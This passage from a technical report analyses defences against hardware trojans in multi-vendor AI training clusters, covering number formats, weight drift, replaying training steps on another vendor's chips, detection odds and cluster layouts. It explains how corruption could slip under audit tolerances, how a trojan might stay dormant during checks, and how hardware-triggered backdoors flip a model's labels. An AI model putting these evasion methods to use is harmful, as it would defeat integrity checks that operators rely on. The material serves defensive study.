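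In training, the size of a difference also depends on how the chip stores the result. The last digit of an FP32 number is worth about one part in 10 million. If the software stores the result in bfloat16, the difference usually disappears, because both chips' answers round to the same value. Occasionally the answers fall on either side of a rounding boundary, and the stored values then differ by 0.4 to 0.8%, the distance between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers. A comparison of two healthy chips can therefore show many exact matches and a few differences that look large.

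### Formats that two chips may not share

The two vendors' chips can also start from slightly different numbers, because they don't support all the same formats or encode them the same way.

| Format | Significant binary digits | Largest value | Difference between vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | None in storage |
| FP16 | 11 | 65,504 | None in storage |
| TF32 | 11 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | In hardware on the B200 and MI300X, emulated on the MI350X |
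| FP8, E4M3 | 4 | 448, or 240 on the MI300X | Different encoding on the MI300X |
| FP8, E5M2 | 3 | 57,344 | Different encoding on the MI300X |
| FP4, E2M1 | 2 | 6 | Different ways of scaling blocks |

The names of the smallest formats give the number of bits for the exponent and the fraction. E4M3 has four exponent bits and three fraction bits, which gives it more precision but less range than E5M2. The Open Compute Project publishes shared definitions of both. These definitions specify how a chip stores a number but not how it adds a list of numbers, so two chips that follow them can still give different totals.

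The MI300X uses a different FP8 encoding, in which most bit patterns stand for half the value they have in the common one. If an Nvidia pool sent FP8 numbers to an MI300X pool without conversion, the AMD chips would read them at half their size. Even with conversion, a value of 300, which fits in Nvidia's E4M3, would exceed the MI300X's maximum of 240. An operator can avoid both problems by exchanging data between pools in bfloat16 or FP32, but this doubles or quadruples the traffic.

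FP4 has only eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), so software divides numbers into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. The common MX formats use blocks of 32 numbers and a scale that is a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and a finer scale. If the largest number in a block is 10, a scale of 2 turns it into 5, which FP4 has to round to 4 or 6, so the chip reads it back as 8 or 12. A scale of about 1.67 turns it into 6, which the chip reads back as roughly 10. Two pools that used different scaling would therefore train with noticeably different numbers, even before they did any addition.

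TF32 is a shortened form of FP32 for faster matrix multiplication. According to Zhang and colleagues, the B200 has it in hardware and the MI350X does not. Khattak and colleagues list hardware TF32 for the MI350X's generation but did not test it. The MI350X emulates TF32 with three bfloat16 multiplications. The usual method splits each input into a large part and a small correction, both in bfloat16. For example, 257 doesn't fit in bfloat16, but 256 and 1 do. To calculate 257 × 257, the chip adds 256 × 256, 256 × 1 and 1 × 256 and leaves out the smallest product, 1 × 1. The result is 66,048, while hardware TF32 would give the exact answer, 66,049.

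Emulating TF32 with pairs of bfloat16 numbers can also be more accurate than native TF32, because TF32 shortens each input to 11 significant bits, while a pair of bfloat16 numbers can hold about 16. Either way, the two vendors' results differ slightly even when both chips are working correctly.

### Where copies of the weights drift apart

Data parallelism requires every pool to have an identical copy of the weights. Small differences in the pools' gradients are harmless if every copy receives exactly the same total from the all-reduce. HetCCL ensures this by computing each piece of the total in only one pool, which then sends it to the other. If each pool added up the contributions itself, in its own order, the totals could differ.

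The copies can still diverge after the all-reduce. To limit the size of an update, many training programs calculate the gradient's overall length and shrink the gradient if it is too long. The length is calculated from a sum of billions of squares, so two pools may get slightly different lengths and shrink the same gradient by different amounts. The update often uses a square root and a division, which the vendors' code may round differently. Finally, each pool may convert its FP32 weights to bfloat16 or FP8 for the next step. If the software rounds up or down at random to avoid bias, as some low-precision methods do, the pools need the same random numbers.

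Let d be the difference between the two copies of one weight. If both pools subtract the same update but make rounding errors e_A and e_B, then after the step

d_new = d_old + e_A − e_B.

In this simple case, nothing corrects the gap between the copies. Suppose the two errors differ by one part in 10 million of the weight's value at every step. If the differences are random, most cancel, and after a million steps the gap is about 1,000 times the single-step gap, or 0.01% of the weight. If they are always in the same direction, the gap reaches 10%. The pools would then be calculating gradients for two different models and applying the average to both.

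An operator can prevent the drift by calculating each new weight once and broadcasting the result, so that every copy receives the same bits. Many training programs already do something similar to save memory. Each accelerator receives the gradient total for its share of the weights, updates that share and sends the new weights to the others. If weights and gradients have the same number of bytes, this needs no more traffic than a ring all-reduce, because the accelerators pass round new weights instead of gradient totals. A simpler but weaker remedy is to let each pool update its own weights and copy one pool's weights to the others every few hundred steps.

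Broadcasting also lets a compromised pool write false weights directly into the other pools' copies, and comparing the copies afterwards would not expose the false weights. If each pool does its own updates, a false update stays in the pool that made it, but rounding then makes the copies differ even when no pool is compromised.

Drift between pools isn't a problem when each pool holds different layers of a single pipeline, because there is only one copy of each weight. Some training methods deliberately allow drift. In local SGD, each worker trains its own copy of the model for several steps before the workers combine their changes, so they communicate less often.

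### When the loss curve changes

Two runs on identical hardware can have slightly different losses if they use different random starting weights or see the data in a different order. A difference between vendors is probably harmless if it is no larger than this ordinary variation and fluctuates around zero. More worrying signs are a gap that keeps growing, a loss that is consistently higher on one vendor's chips, or sudden spikes in only one pool. Systematic errors matter more than random errors of the same size because averaging does not remove them.

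The Chinese company Ant Group encountered such problems when it trained its Ling models on several kinds of accelerator to save money and use whatever chips were available. Its report *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes training Ling-Plus, a model with 290 billion parameters, on 9 trillion tokens using five hardware configurations, identified only by letters. Training on a trillion tokens cost an estimated 6.35 million yuan on the fastest chips and about 5.08 million on slower ones, a saving of 20%.

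The report is mostly about moving training from one type of chip to another. Its engineers found that even when basic operations matched on both platforms, minor precision errors could build up over a long run and lead to significantly different outcomes. They also saw diverging losses, loss spikes and uneven use of the model's experts. The report links these problems to hardware and to small changes in the model's structure, so numerical differences were probably not the only cause.

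Ant Group's remedies included working with hardware vendors to make basic operations consistent, monitoring the run for anomalies and restarting automatically from checkpoints. The company also adopted EDiT, a form of local SGD that tracks how much each worker's weights have changed since the last exchange. EDiT leaves out workers whose changes are abnormal, gives less influence to noisy ones and limits the size of the combined update. It was designed to deal with bad data and slow machines. It might also catch a crude trojan, but it could miss one that makes small, steady changes.

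*Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a later report on the Ling 2.0 models, shows much closer agreement. The Ling engineers aligned the two platforms' calculations as closely as they could, then compared the loss of Ling-flash-2.0 on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs and on other GPUs. The differences fluctuated around zero, with a mean within one-thousandth, and the engineers judged them too small to affect training. This matches the pattern of harmless variation and suggests that careful engineering can remove most of the problems the earlier report describes.

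### Anthropic's missing tokens

Small differences matter more when a program chooses between options, because a change in the last digit can reverse the choice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives an example from inference. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. To generate text, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software picks from the most likely ones.

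In December 2024, Anthropic found that the TPU version of its model occasionally dropped the most probable token. The model calculated probabilities in bfloat16, but the TPU's compiler converted some operations to FP32 to speed them up, so different steps could rank different tokens first. For example, one step might calculate a top probability of 0.4010 in FP32, while another stores it in bfloat16 as 0.4004. If the software then looks for a token with a probability of at least 0.4010, it will find none and drop the most probable token.

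Anthropic first added a workaround for the precision problem. In late August 2025, it deployed code that fixed the problem and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a separate compiler bug, which sometimes made a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic does not say what share of requests it affected. The 16% peak in the same report is for an unrelated fault that sent requests to the wrong servers.

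Anthropic rolled the code back in September, switched to an exact method and moved some more operations to FP32, accepting a small loss of efficiency. Diagnosis had been slow partly because the three faults had different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's tests also missed the decline in quality, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Both token-selection faults were in the TPU software, so they do not show that one vendor's chips are less accurate than another's. But an operator with several platforms could find it just as hard to tell a trojan from an ordinary bug.

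### Mixed jobs and final model quality

None of the studies cited here compares the finished model from a mixed-vendor job with the same model trained on one vendor's chips. Meta compared only single-vendor runs. *HETHUB* (2024) tested a much larger mixed job than HetCCL's, with 128 AMD GPUs and 640 accelerators of another, unnamed type, but its aim was to measure speed and scalability.

A controlled study would train the same model in a mixed job and on each vendor's chips alone, with the same starting weights, data order and number formats. It would also need to repeat the comparison with several sets of starting weights to distinguish a real loss of quality from ordinary variation. That would be extremely expensive at frontier scale, so an answer is more likely to come from smaller models. A small test could still miss errors that build up only over a very long run.

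## Checking one vendor's results on another vendor's chips

An operator that owns two vendors' chips can repeat a sample of the training steps run on one vendor's chips on the other's, then compare the results to find any that a trojan has corrupted. Most research on repeating training addresses a different problem, in which a customer pays a company to train a model and wants evidence that the company did the agreed work. The methods carry over to altered chips, but none of the studies cited here tried them on a chip with a trojan.

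### Recording and repeating a step

During the main run, software records everything that determines a step's result. After the step, the software decides at random whether to check the result. If it does, a small pool of the second vendor's chips starts from the recorded state and repeats the step. The software compares the two results, accepts differences within the tolerance and reports larger ones to engineers.

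Repeating a training step requires more than the weights and the batch. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also stores the running averages that the update rule keeps for each weight, the position in the learning-rate schedule (which sets the size of updates), the step count, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the training data. Recording a random seed works only if both vendors' software turns it into the same numbers. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) notes that an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU generate three different sequences from one seed. Its software calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so every chip produces the same sequence.

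These records are large. The state of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 840 GB, with 4 bytes for each weight and for each of its two running averages. Saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take 84 petabytes. Donaghy and colleagues kept a full checkpoint every 100 steps and only a hash, a short fingerprint of the state, for each step. An auditor checking a random step has to repeat about 50 steps on average to reach it. On another vendor's chips, rounding differences would build up over those steps, so the tolerance would have to be wider.

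An operator could avoid this by holding each step's starting state until the step ends, then saving it only if the software selects that step. With 1,000 accelerators, each would hold less than 1 GB of the 840 GB. The software should copy the state at every step, because if it made copies only before a check, a trojan could detect the extra traffic and stay dormant for that step. Xia and colleagues similarly draw their sample only after the trainer has sealed the records with hashes.

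The checking pool can be much smaller than the cluster. The audit tool that Donaghy and colleagues built repeats each GPU's share of the batch in turn on one machine, then adds the gradients in the order the cluster used. A pool with a hundredth of the cluster's computing power would take about 100 times as long to repeat each step, so it could check 1% of the steps without falling behind.

### The chance of catching a corrupted step

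If the software checks each step with probability f, and a trojan visibly corrupts n steps, the chance of checking at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 1%, the chance is 1% for one corrupted step, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. It reaches 99% at 459. For a given f, the chance depends only on the number of corrupted steps, not on the length of the run.

The formula assumes that the software selects each step independently and that the suspect chip cannot predict the selection, so the random numbers should not come from the accelerators. It also assumes that the error exceeds the tolerance and that the checking chips do not make the same error.

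Checking later steps does not make up for missing an earlier one because, as Xia and colleagues explain, a step that starts from corrupted weights can itself be correct. Random checks are therefore good at finding a trojan that acts often but likely to miss one that acts only once.

To do serious damage, a single step would probably have to change the weights a lot, so the operator could look for large changes. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by how much the loss changed and how large the update was. In each of three 200-step runs, they quadrupled the learning rate at five steps, and the top 15% of the ranking contained three of the five. When they skipped five updates instead, the top 15% contained one of the five in one run and none in the other two. An operator could check unusual steps more often but should still choose part of the sample completely at random.

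The software is also much more likely to catch a short attack if it checks single steps rather than long intervals. Repeating every step in 1% of all 100-step intervals takes the same amount of checking as repeating 1% of single steps. But 300 consecutive corrupted steps fall into only three or four of those intervals, so the chance of catching them drops from 95% to between 3% and 4%.

### Choosing the tolerance

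An operator cannot check one chip against another by requiring identical results if the two chips use different arithmetic. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that a language model's outputs matched exactly in every test between Nvidia GPUs of the same type and in no test between an A100 and an H100. With two vendors' chips running ordinary software, a check for exact matches would raise an alarm at almost every step.

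Even a limit that looks generous can cause too many false alarms, because each step produces so many numbers. If healthy chips exceed the limit for one gradient value in a million, a model with a billion weights will produce about 1,000 false alarms per checked step. Comparing a few summary figures, such as the overall size of the difference in each layer, is more practical. If healthy chips exceed the limit on these figures in one check in 1,000, a run with 1,000 checked steps will have about one false alarm.

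To set the limit, the operator has to measure how much healthy chips differ. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), which studies an error check for matrix multiplication, used 20,000 error-free multiplications on one Nvidia T4 to estimate the check's false-alarm rate. According to the paper, its repeatability result applies only to that combination of GPU, driver and software, so the operator would need to measure again after a major software update. If a trojan were already active during the measurements, the limit would allow for its errors.

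*TAO* (2025) sets a separate limit for each operation on how far results may differ, because one limit for the whole model would be too loose for some operations and too tight for others. The limits are based on both the worst rounding error that theory allows and the differences measured between accelerators.

A loose tolerance lets small deliberate errors pass. Suppose the tolerance is 1%, and a trojan shifts one weight by 0.5% of its usual update at every step, always in the same direction. No single check would find the error, but after 100,000 steps the weight would have moved by the equivalent of 500 extra updates. Random rounding errors of the same size would mostly cancel, leaving a shift of about 1.6 updates. Xia and colleagues reject tolerances for this reason and require identical results, which limits their method to matching hardware and software.

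The operator can make such an attack harder by averaging the signed differences over many checks. Over 1,000 checked steps, random differences of 0.5% would average out to about 0.02%, while a steady shift of 0.5% would remain. But healthy chips from two vendors can differ steadily in one direction, for example because one cuts off digits where the other rounds to nearest. The operator would have to measure that bias first.

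Evidence from software testing suggests that tightening a tolerance is not always enough. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) applied stricter checks to programs that a standard test had accepted as correct to within about 1%, and nearly 1,500 failed. With a limit of 0.01% for 32-bit numbers, the standard test still accepted 1,263 faulty programs. The test used random inputs of fixed shapes, and some faults appeared only under other conditions, such as an unusually large number. Repeating a real training step has an advantage over such a test because the checking chips receive the same data that triggered any data-dependent error in the main run.

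### Srivastava, Arora and Boneh's rounding log

The operator can instead remove the rounding differences, and then needs no tolerance when comparing results. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) did this across different types of Nvidia GPU in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The company training the model calculates in 64-bit precision and rounds each layer's output to 32 bits, which removes most small differences between GPUs.

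Two GPUs may round a value near a rounding boundary in opposite directions, so the trainer logs which way it rounded such values and the auditor rounds them the same way. For example, if the trainer got 1.4999 and rounded it down to 1, an auditor that got 1.5001 would also round down to 1.

Both sides hash the weights at each checkpoint and store the hashes in a tree, where each upper hash is computed from the two below it. If the top hashes differ, the two sides follow the first differing branch at each level down to the first checkpoint where the weights disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten comparisons.

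Srivastava and colleagues tested every pairing of an A40, a Titan XP and an RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, a 23-million-parameter image classifier, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter language model. The weights matched exactly in every pairing. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The compressed log took about 96 MB per step for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2, but the auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the logged values per step.

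The log would be a bigger problem for a large model. GPT-2's batch had only 512 tokens, while each OPEN-1B batch had 4.7 million. If the log grew in proportion to the batch, it would take up roughly 180 GB per step at OPEN-1B's batch size, even with a model as small as GPT-2. Current AI accelerators are also much slower in 64-bit arithmetic than in the lower-precision formats used for training. Srivastava and colleagues left distributed training to future work.

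The auditor also has to trust part of the log. A dishonest trainer could log false rounding directions for values near a rounding boundary, and the auditor would copy them. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a trainer could not plant an arbitrary backdoor with so few choices, but they do not analyze this fully. An altered chip that wrote its own log would be limited to the same choices.

### Exact agreement between AMD and Nvidia

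Two of the same researchers, Boneh and Srivastava, later worked on a method that leaves the original run unchanged. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes how three generations of Nvidia GPU add and round, and presents software that repeats their matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. The software matched the GPUs exactly on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices. It does not yet cover complete models or other vendors' accelerators.

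Donaghy and colleagues instead make every chip follow the same rules. They use RepOps, a software library that adds numbers in a fixed order and was described earlier in *Verde* (2025). Where chips handle numbers differently, RepOps follows the least capable one. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, for example, so RepOps makes the other chips do the same. Donaghy and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model with RepOps on 48 Nvidia H100s. Training was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with standard software. The model's audit tool supports Nvidia GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple chips.

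Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's GB200 in *CertiSum*, the closest test to what an operator of a mixed cluster needs. CertiSum uses MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which blocks of 32 numbers share a scale, so every value is a small whole number times a power of two. For blocks with equal scales, each product is at most 144 in the smallest common unit, and the sum of 100,000 products is at most 14.4 million. FP32 holds every whole number exactly up to 2²⁴, about 16.8 million, so nothing needs rounding and the order of addition doesn't change the result.

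Unequal scales can push a sum over the limit. CertiSum therefore calculates an upper bound for each sum, keeps the chip's normal result if the bound is low enough, and otherwise recalculates the sum exactly by a slower method. In one 200-step run, 99.2% of matrix-multiplication results were within the limit.

Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model for 200 steps on each of two datasets. The losses, the fingerprints taken at each step and the final weights were identical on the two vendors' chips. With the vendors' ordinary software, the losses differed starting at the first step, by a median of 0.75% on one dataset and 1.19% on the other.

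| Work | Hardware | Exact match | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Three types of Nvidia GPU | Training of two small models | 1.2 to 1.7 times the training time, plus rounding logs |
| Badash and colleagues | Nvidia GPUs and ordinary processors | Matrix multiplications | No change to the original run, but a slow repeat |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Nvidia GPUs, ordinary processors, Apple chips | Any step of a 1.6-billion-parameter run, by design | 5.2 to 6.8 times slower |
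| Xia and colleagues | Matching Nvidia GPUs | 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters | 13% to 50% more time for the 7-billion-parameter model |
| Rhyner and colleagues | AMD MI350X and Nvidia GB200 | 200 steps of an 8-billion-parameter model | 12% to 61% more time than inexact MXFP4 with larger inputs |

CertiSum's tests used at most four GPUs per vendor, and each step in the comparison between vendors processed one sequence of 4,096 tokens. The method is unproven for the longer number formats that many training runs use. Rhyner and colleagues expect it to work with 8-bit formats but to need the slower calculation more often. They designed it for debugging and audits, and the chips they tested it on were presumably sound. If exact agreement scales up, an operator could treat a single differing bit as an alarm, and an attacker could no longer hide small errors within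 a tolerance.

### Finding a checker from another foundry

Even exactly matching results can be wrong if the same foundry made both chips. TSMC makes AMD's accelerators and probably Nvidia's. Someone there could add a circuit to both chips that replaces a result with zero when a certain pattern appears in the data. Because the repeated step would contain the same pattern, both chips would return zero and the software would accept it. The attacker would have to alter two different designs but would not have to tamper with the check.

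Repeating a step on another day could expose a trojan that acts only on a certain date, even if the repeat runs on the same chip. An operator should therefore vary the delay between the original step and the check.

Server processors could also do the checking, which widens the choice of foundries. Intel makes many of its server processors in its own factories, and those processors could run software like Hawkeye to repeat some of the cluster's matrix multiplications. They are far too slow to repeat 1% of a frontier run, but an operator could use them to check a few calculations, or to determine which result is correct when two accelerators produce different ones.

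A processor can also check a matrix multiplication without repeating it. If an accelerator returns C as the product of A and B, the processor picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. Xia and colleagues tested this method, known as Freivalds' check, on whole numbers. With floating-point numbers, the comparison again needs a tolerance.

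### Investigating a disagreement

When two vendors' results differ by more than the tolerance, the comparison does not show which is wrong. Engineers can begin by repeating the step on the original chip and on others of the same type. If only one chip gives the unusual result, it is probably defective. If all the chips of that type agree with each other but not with the second vendor's, the cause could be a software bug, an unusual rounding difference or a trojan in the whole batch.

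To find the operation responsible, engineers can compare the two chips' outputs halfway through the model and keep halving the section that contains the first large difference. In a model with 100 layers, this takes about seven comparisons. They can then give both chips the same inputs for that layer and calculate the right answer in high precision on a third company's processor. Anthropic's trouble with missing tokens suggests the cause will often be an ordinary software bug. Engineers should keep the original records even if the error does not recur, because the conditions that trigger a trojan may have passed.

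### Different answers from one finished model

A finished model tested on one kind of chip may behave differently on another. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, altered image classifiers so that a chosen picture received one label on one Nvidia GPU and a different label on another. The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts for most pairs of GPUs and barely affected the models' accuracy on other pictures.

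The GPUs in these experiments were unaltered. Möller and colleagues changed the model so that the chosen picture lay almost exactly between two labels, and ordinary rounding differences could change which label it received. They tested only image classifiers and Nvidia GPUs, but they expect that using several vendors would give an attacker more differences to exploit. One further training step on clean data removed most of the backdoors.

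A tolerance on the model's numerical outputs could miss this attack, because the outputs differ only slightly even when the labels are different. An operator should also compare the final answers and test the model on every type of chip that will run it.

### Leaks and dormant shutdowns

Repeating steps can reveal only changes to the results. A trojan can leak weights while leaving every calculation correct, so the two vendors' results would still match. The checking pool also needs a readable copy of the weights for each step it repeats, so another vendor's chips could leak them too.

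If a trojan is designed to stop the chips, they compute correctly until its trigger occurs. Even if the operator checked every step, the two vendors' results could all match until the chips stopped.

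## Cluster layouts compared: protection and cost

Imagine an operator planning a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, in racks of 72 and with one NIC per accelerator. It could divide its purchases in five ways:

- One vendor supplies every accelerator, NIC and switch, all from foundry A.
- A different vendor supplies each layer: accelerators from foundry A, NICs from B and switches from C.
- Two vendor pools of 50,000 accelerators run separate jobs. Every chip in one pool comes from foundry A, and every chip in the other from foundry B.
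- The same two pools share one mixed job.
- A main vendor supplies 99,000 accelerators from foundry A, and a checking pool of 1,000 accelerators from foundry B repeats some of the training steps.

The table shows the worst that one compromised foundry could do if it had put a trojan in every chip it made for the cluster. For simplicity, we assume that all the accelerators are equally fast, that scale-up switches come from the same foundry as the accelerators beside them, and that the NICs encrypt all traffic between racks.

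| Layout | Stop | Leak | Corrupt | Accelerators left after a stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor | The whole cluster | Everything | Everything | None |
| A vendor per layer | The whole cluster, from any layer | Whatever the NICs carry; the accelerators' weights, if there is a way out | Everything, from the accelerators or the NICs | None, or 100,000 without a network |
| Two pools, separate jobs | One pool | One pool's model | One pool's job | 50,000 |
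| Two pools, one mixed job | The whole job | The whole model | The whole job | 50,000, if the job can restart on them |
| Main vendor and checking pool | The main pool | The whole model, from either pool | The whole job, with a good chance of detection | 1,000 |

### One vendor, or one for each layer

With a single vendor, foundry A could put trojans in both the accelerators and the NICs, so that the accelerators read the weights and the NICs send them out. If the trojans stopped the accelerators, the operator would still have its checkpoints but no working chips to load them on. Engineers might find the trigger and avoid it, for example by setting the clocks back if the trigger is a date. Otherwise, training could resume only when replacements arrived, which could take a long time while the leading foundries are fully booked.

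Buying each layer from a different vendor does not prevent a stoppage, because each layer is a single point of failure. If the accelerators stop, the cluster cannot train. If the NICs or the switches stop, the accelerators still work, but the cluster breaks up into about 1,400 racks that cannot exchange data. With a 5% risk per foundry, the chance that someone can stop training rises from 5% to 14.3%.

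Recovery is easier when the fault is in the network. NICs and Ethernet switches follow common standards, so the operator can replace them with another company's, keep the accelerators and restart from the latest checkpoint.

Separate layers also make it harder to steal the model weights. A trojan in the accelerators can read the weights, but an uncompromised NIC sends data only to destinations set by the software. Switches with a trojan can send packets anywhere, but the trojan can read only their encrypted contents. The attacker may therefore have to alter both the accelerators and the NICs, or both the switches and a chip that holds the keys. If each foundry has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that any particular pair is compromised is 0.25%.

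The NIC is the weak point, because it handles readable data and sends packets itself. The operator can program the switches to drop packets addressed outside the cluster. To get data out, a compromised NIC would then need a compromised switch or a permitted destination that the attacker can reach. Encrypting data on the accelerators before it reaches the NIC would also help, though it would slow the system somewhat. Neither measure stops an accelerator from leaking a key through its power consumption, as Perez and Pagliarini's test chips did.

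### Two pools with separate jobs

If the pool of chips from foundry A stops, the job on foundry B's pool continues. The operator then has to decide whether the stopped job waits for new chips or takes over the working pool. If the stopped job had 30 days left, moving it would delay the other job by at least 30 days.

The pools need separate networks and encryption keys, as well as separate management systems so that an intruder in one can't reach the other. Secrecy lasts only while each model stays in its own pool. Once the operator copies a checkpoint to the other pool, chips from both foundries can read it.

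The main drawback is that the largest job is limited to one pool, so a run that would take 60 days on all 100,000 accelerators takes about 120. An operator with many medium-sized jobs loses much less. For example, Zhang and colleagues report that 99% of training jobs for Meta's recommendation models use 128 GPUs or fewer.

### One job across both pools

A mixed job uses all 100,000 accelerators for one model, but every step needs gradients from both pools. If either pool stops, the other waits for an all-reduce that never finishes.

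A mixed job that cannot restart on one pool is less protected than a job on one vendor's chips. With data parallelism, each pool holds all the weights and contributes to every update, so either foundry can stop the run, leak the model or corrupt it. If each foundry independently has a 5% chance of causing a given harm, the chance of that harm is 9.75% for the mixed job and 5% for the single-vendor job.

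Restarting on the surviving pool changes only the first of these figures. The attacker would have to stop both pools to end the run, which has a 0.25% chance. The chances of a leak and of corruption stay at 9.75%.

If foundry A stops its pool halfway through a 60-day run, the remaining 30 days of work would take about 60 days on foundry B's pool, or slightly less because the job no longer has to exchange data between vendors. The run would finish about a month late.

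### Restarting a checkpoint on the other vendor's chips

A large checkpoint usually consists of many files, each with the piece of the model that one accelerator stored. These pieces match how the old pool divided the model. If pool A split each matrix across eight chips and pool B splits it across four, the loading software has to join the first piece to the second, the third to the fourth, and so on. The software can convert between any two divisions if the checkpoint records each matrix's name and full dimensions, and the position of every piece.

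The checkpoint should store the weights in FP32, because pool B might misread pool A's FP8 or FP4 numbers but can make its own low-precision copies from FP32. The software also has to restore the rest of the training state, as it does when a checking pool repeats a step.

The batch should stay the same size, because changing it can affect how the model learns. Each surviving accelerator then handles twice as many sequences per step. It can process them in small portions and add up the gradients as it goes, which takes longer but needs little extra memory.

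Even so, the job may not fit if the second vendor's chips have less memory. Zhang and colleagues tested a language model of 1.3 billion parameters on two chips. AMD's MI350X kept all the activations in memory and processed 96.4 examples a second, while Nvidia's B200 had to discard and recalculate some of them and processed 71.5. Moving that job from AMD to Nvidia would cut its speed by about a quarter, but a job set up for the B200 should fit on the MI350X without changes. On one of Meta's ranking models, a doubled batch fitted in the MI350X's memory but not the B200's. The operator therefore needs either settings that fit the chip with less memory or tested settings for each chip.

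Meta's models had closely matching losses on the two vendors' chips, which is good evidence that both versions of the code do the same job. It is weaker evidence about changing vendors partway through a run, because each run in the comparison used only one vendor's chips.

An operator should rehearse the restart before it needs one, for example by loading a recent checkpoint on each pool separately, training for a few hundred steps and comparing the losses. A one-hour rehearsal each week would use 0.6% of the cluster's time.

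A restart after corruption needs more care than one after a stoppage. If pool A has already put false values into the weights, pool B will load them and continue training from them. The operator has to go back to a checkpoint saved before the first false update, but may not be able to identify which update that was.

### A main vendor and a checking pool

The checking pool helps with this problem. Its 1,000 accelerators can repeat about 1% of the steps that the other 99,000 carry out. If a trojan corrupts every step by more than the tolerance, the first alarm comes after 100 corrupted steps on average. There is a 99% chance that the corruption began no more than 459 steps before the alarm, so the operator can choose a checkpoint older than that.

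The operator still needs chips to continue training. Every accelerator in the main pool is now suspect, and the checking pool would need about eight years to finish 30 days of the main pool's work. Training could resume sooner if engineers found the faulty operation and wrote code that avoided it. The checking pool provides a warning and a clean starting point, but almost no spare capacity. If the main pool stops working, the operator is hardly better off than it would be with one vendor.

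Foundry B's chips could themselves leak the weights they receive or report false mismatches that lead the operator to halt a healthy run. Isolating the pool can reduce the risk of leaks. It has to receive large training states but returns only a few summary figures, so a narrow, monitored link is enough for its replies. To guard against false mismatches, the operator can repeat a disputed calculation on a third company's processor before halting the run.

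### When both pools come from one foundry

All the benefits of two pools described so far depend on the two vendors using separate foundries. If foundry A made both vendors' chips and altered all of them, it could stop both pools at once and leave no accelerators to restart on. It could also read both models and corrupt both jobs.

Using two vendors that share a foundry still helps if the attacker can reach only one vendor's chips, as might an employee with access to one customer's layout files. Suppose there is a 3% chance that someone alters every chip the foundry makes and, for each vendor, a separate chance of about 2% that someone alters only that vendor's chips. Each vendor's total risk is still 5%. The chance of losing both pools is then about 3%, compared with 5% for one vendor and 0.25% for two separate foundries. Sharing a foundry therefore removes about 60% of the risk reduction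 that separate foundries would provide, and would remove all of it if every attack affected the whole foundry.

Two designers at one foundry do still protect against a change that one designer made in its own logic or firmware.

Anthropic may be close to this case. It uses accelerators from four designers, but the filing for its planned stock-market listing, dated 26 October 2026, describes heavy dependence on TSMC. The Tribune's *Anthropic warns TSMC disruptions could hit AI chip supply, threaten business* quotes a passage stating that new factories outside Taiwan may not materially reduce the risk "within the foreseeable future". The filing discusses blockades, disasters and trade restrictions, not trojans, but the same concentration matters for trojans too. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*, adds that Anthropic's computing capacity relies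 on a few chip and memory makers, mainly in East Asia.

Anthropic's rumoured chip from Samsung would bring in a second foundry. But Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, describes it as an inference chip, so it might not help with training.

### What a second vendor costs

Duplicate engineering is the cost that has changed most in 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reports Anthropic's claim that preparing its software for a new type of chip used to take 6 to 12 months and dozens of engineers. Anthropic says its AI model Claude Mythos Preview, which it sells, did part of that work for AMD's MI355X in about three days. That part covered only prompt processing, the stage of inference in which a model reads its input, for a single model. Training also needs code for the backward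 calculation, for weight updates and for communication across thousands of chips.

The table shows the estimated extra cost of two pools of 50,000 accelerators over a single-vendor cluster. The estimates are based on a price of $35,000 per accelerator, or $3.5 billion for all 100,000.

| Cost | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lost speed, separate jobs | None per accelerator, but the largest job is half the size | Follows from the layout |
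| Lost speed, mixed job | Steps 7.6% longer, like losing 7,100 accelerators ($250 million) | Wang and colleagues measured 7.6% with two servers; assumed to hold for the cluster |
| Duplicate engineering | $25 million | Assumption: 50 engineers for a year at $500,000 each |
| Spare parts | 485 spare accelerators instead of 460 ($0.9 million) | Assumption: 0.4% of accelerators are under repair on average |
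| Idle capacity | 2,000 accelerators ($70 million) | Assumption: separate pools leave another 2% idle |
| Smaller orders | $70 million | Assumption: the operator loses a 2% volume discount |
| More suppliers to vet | $10 million | Assumption: cost of vetting one more vendor |

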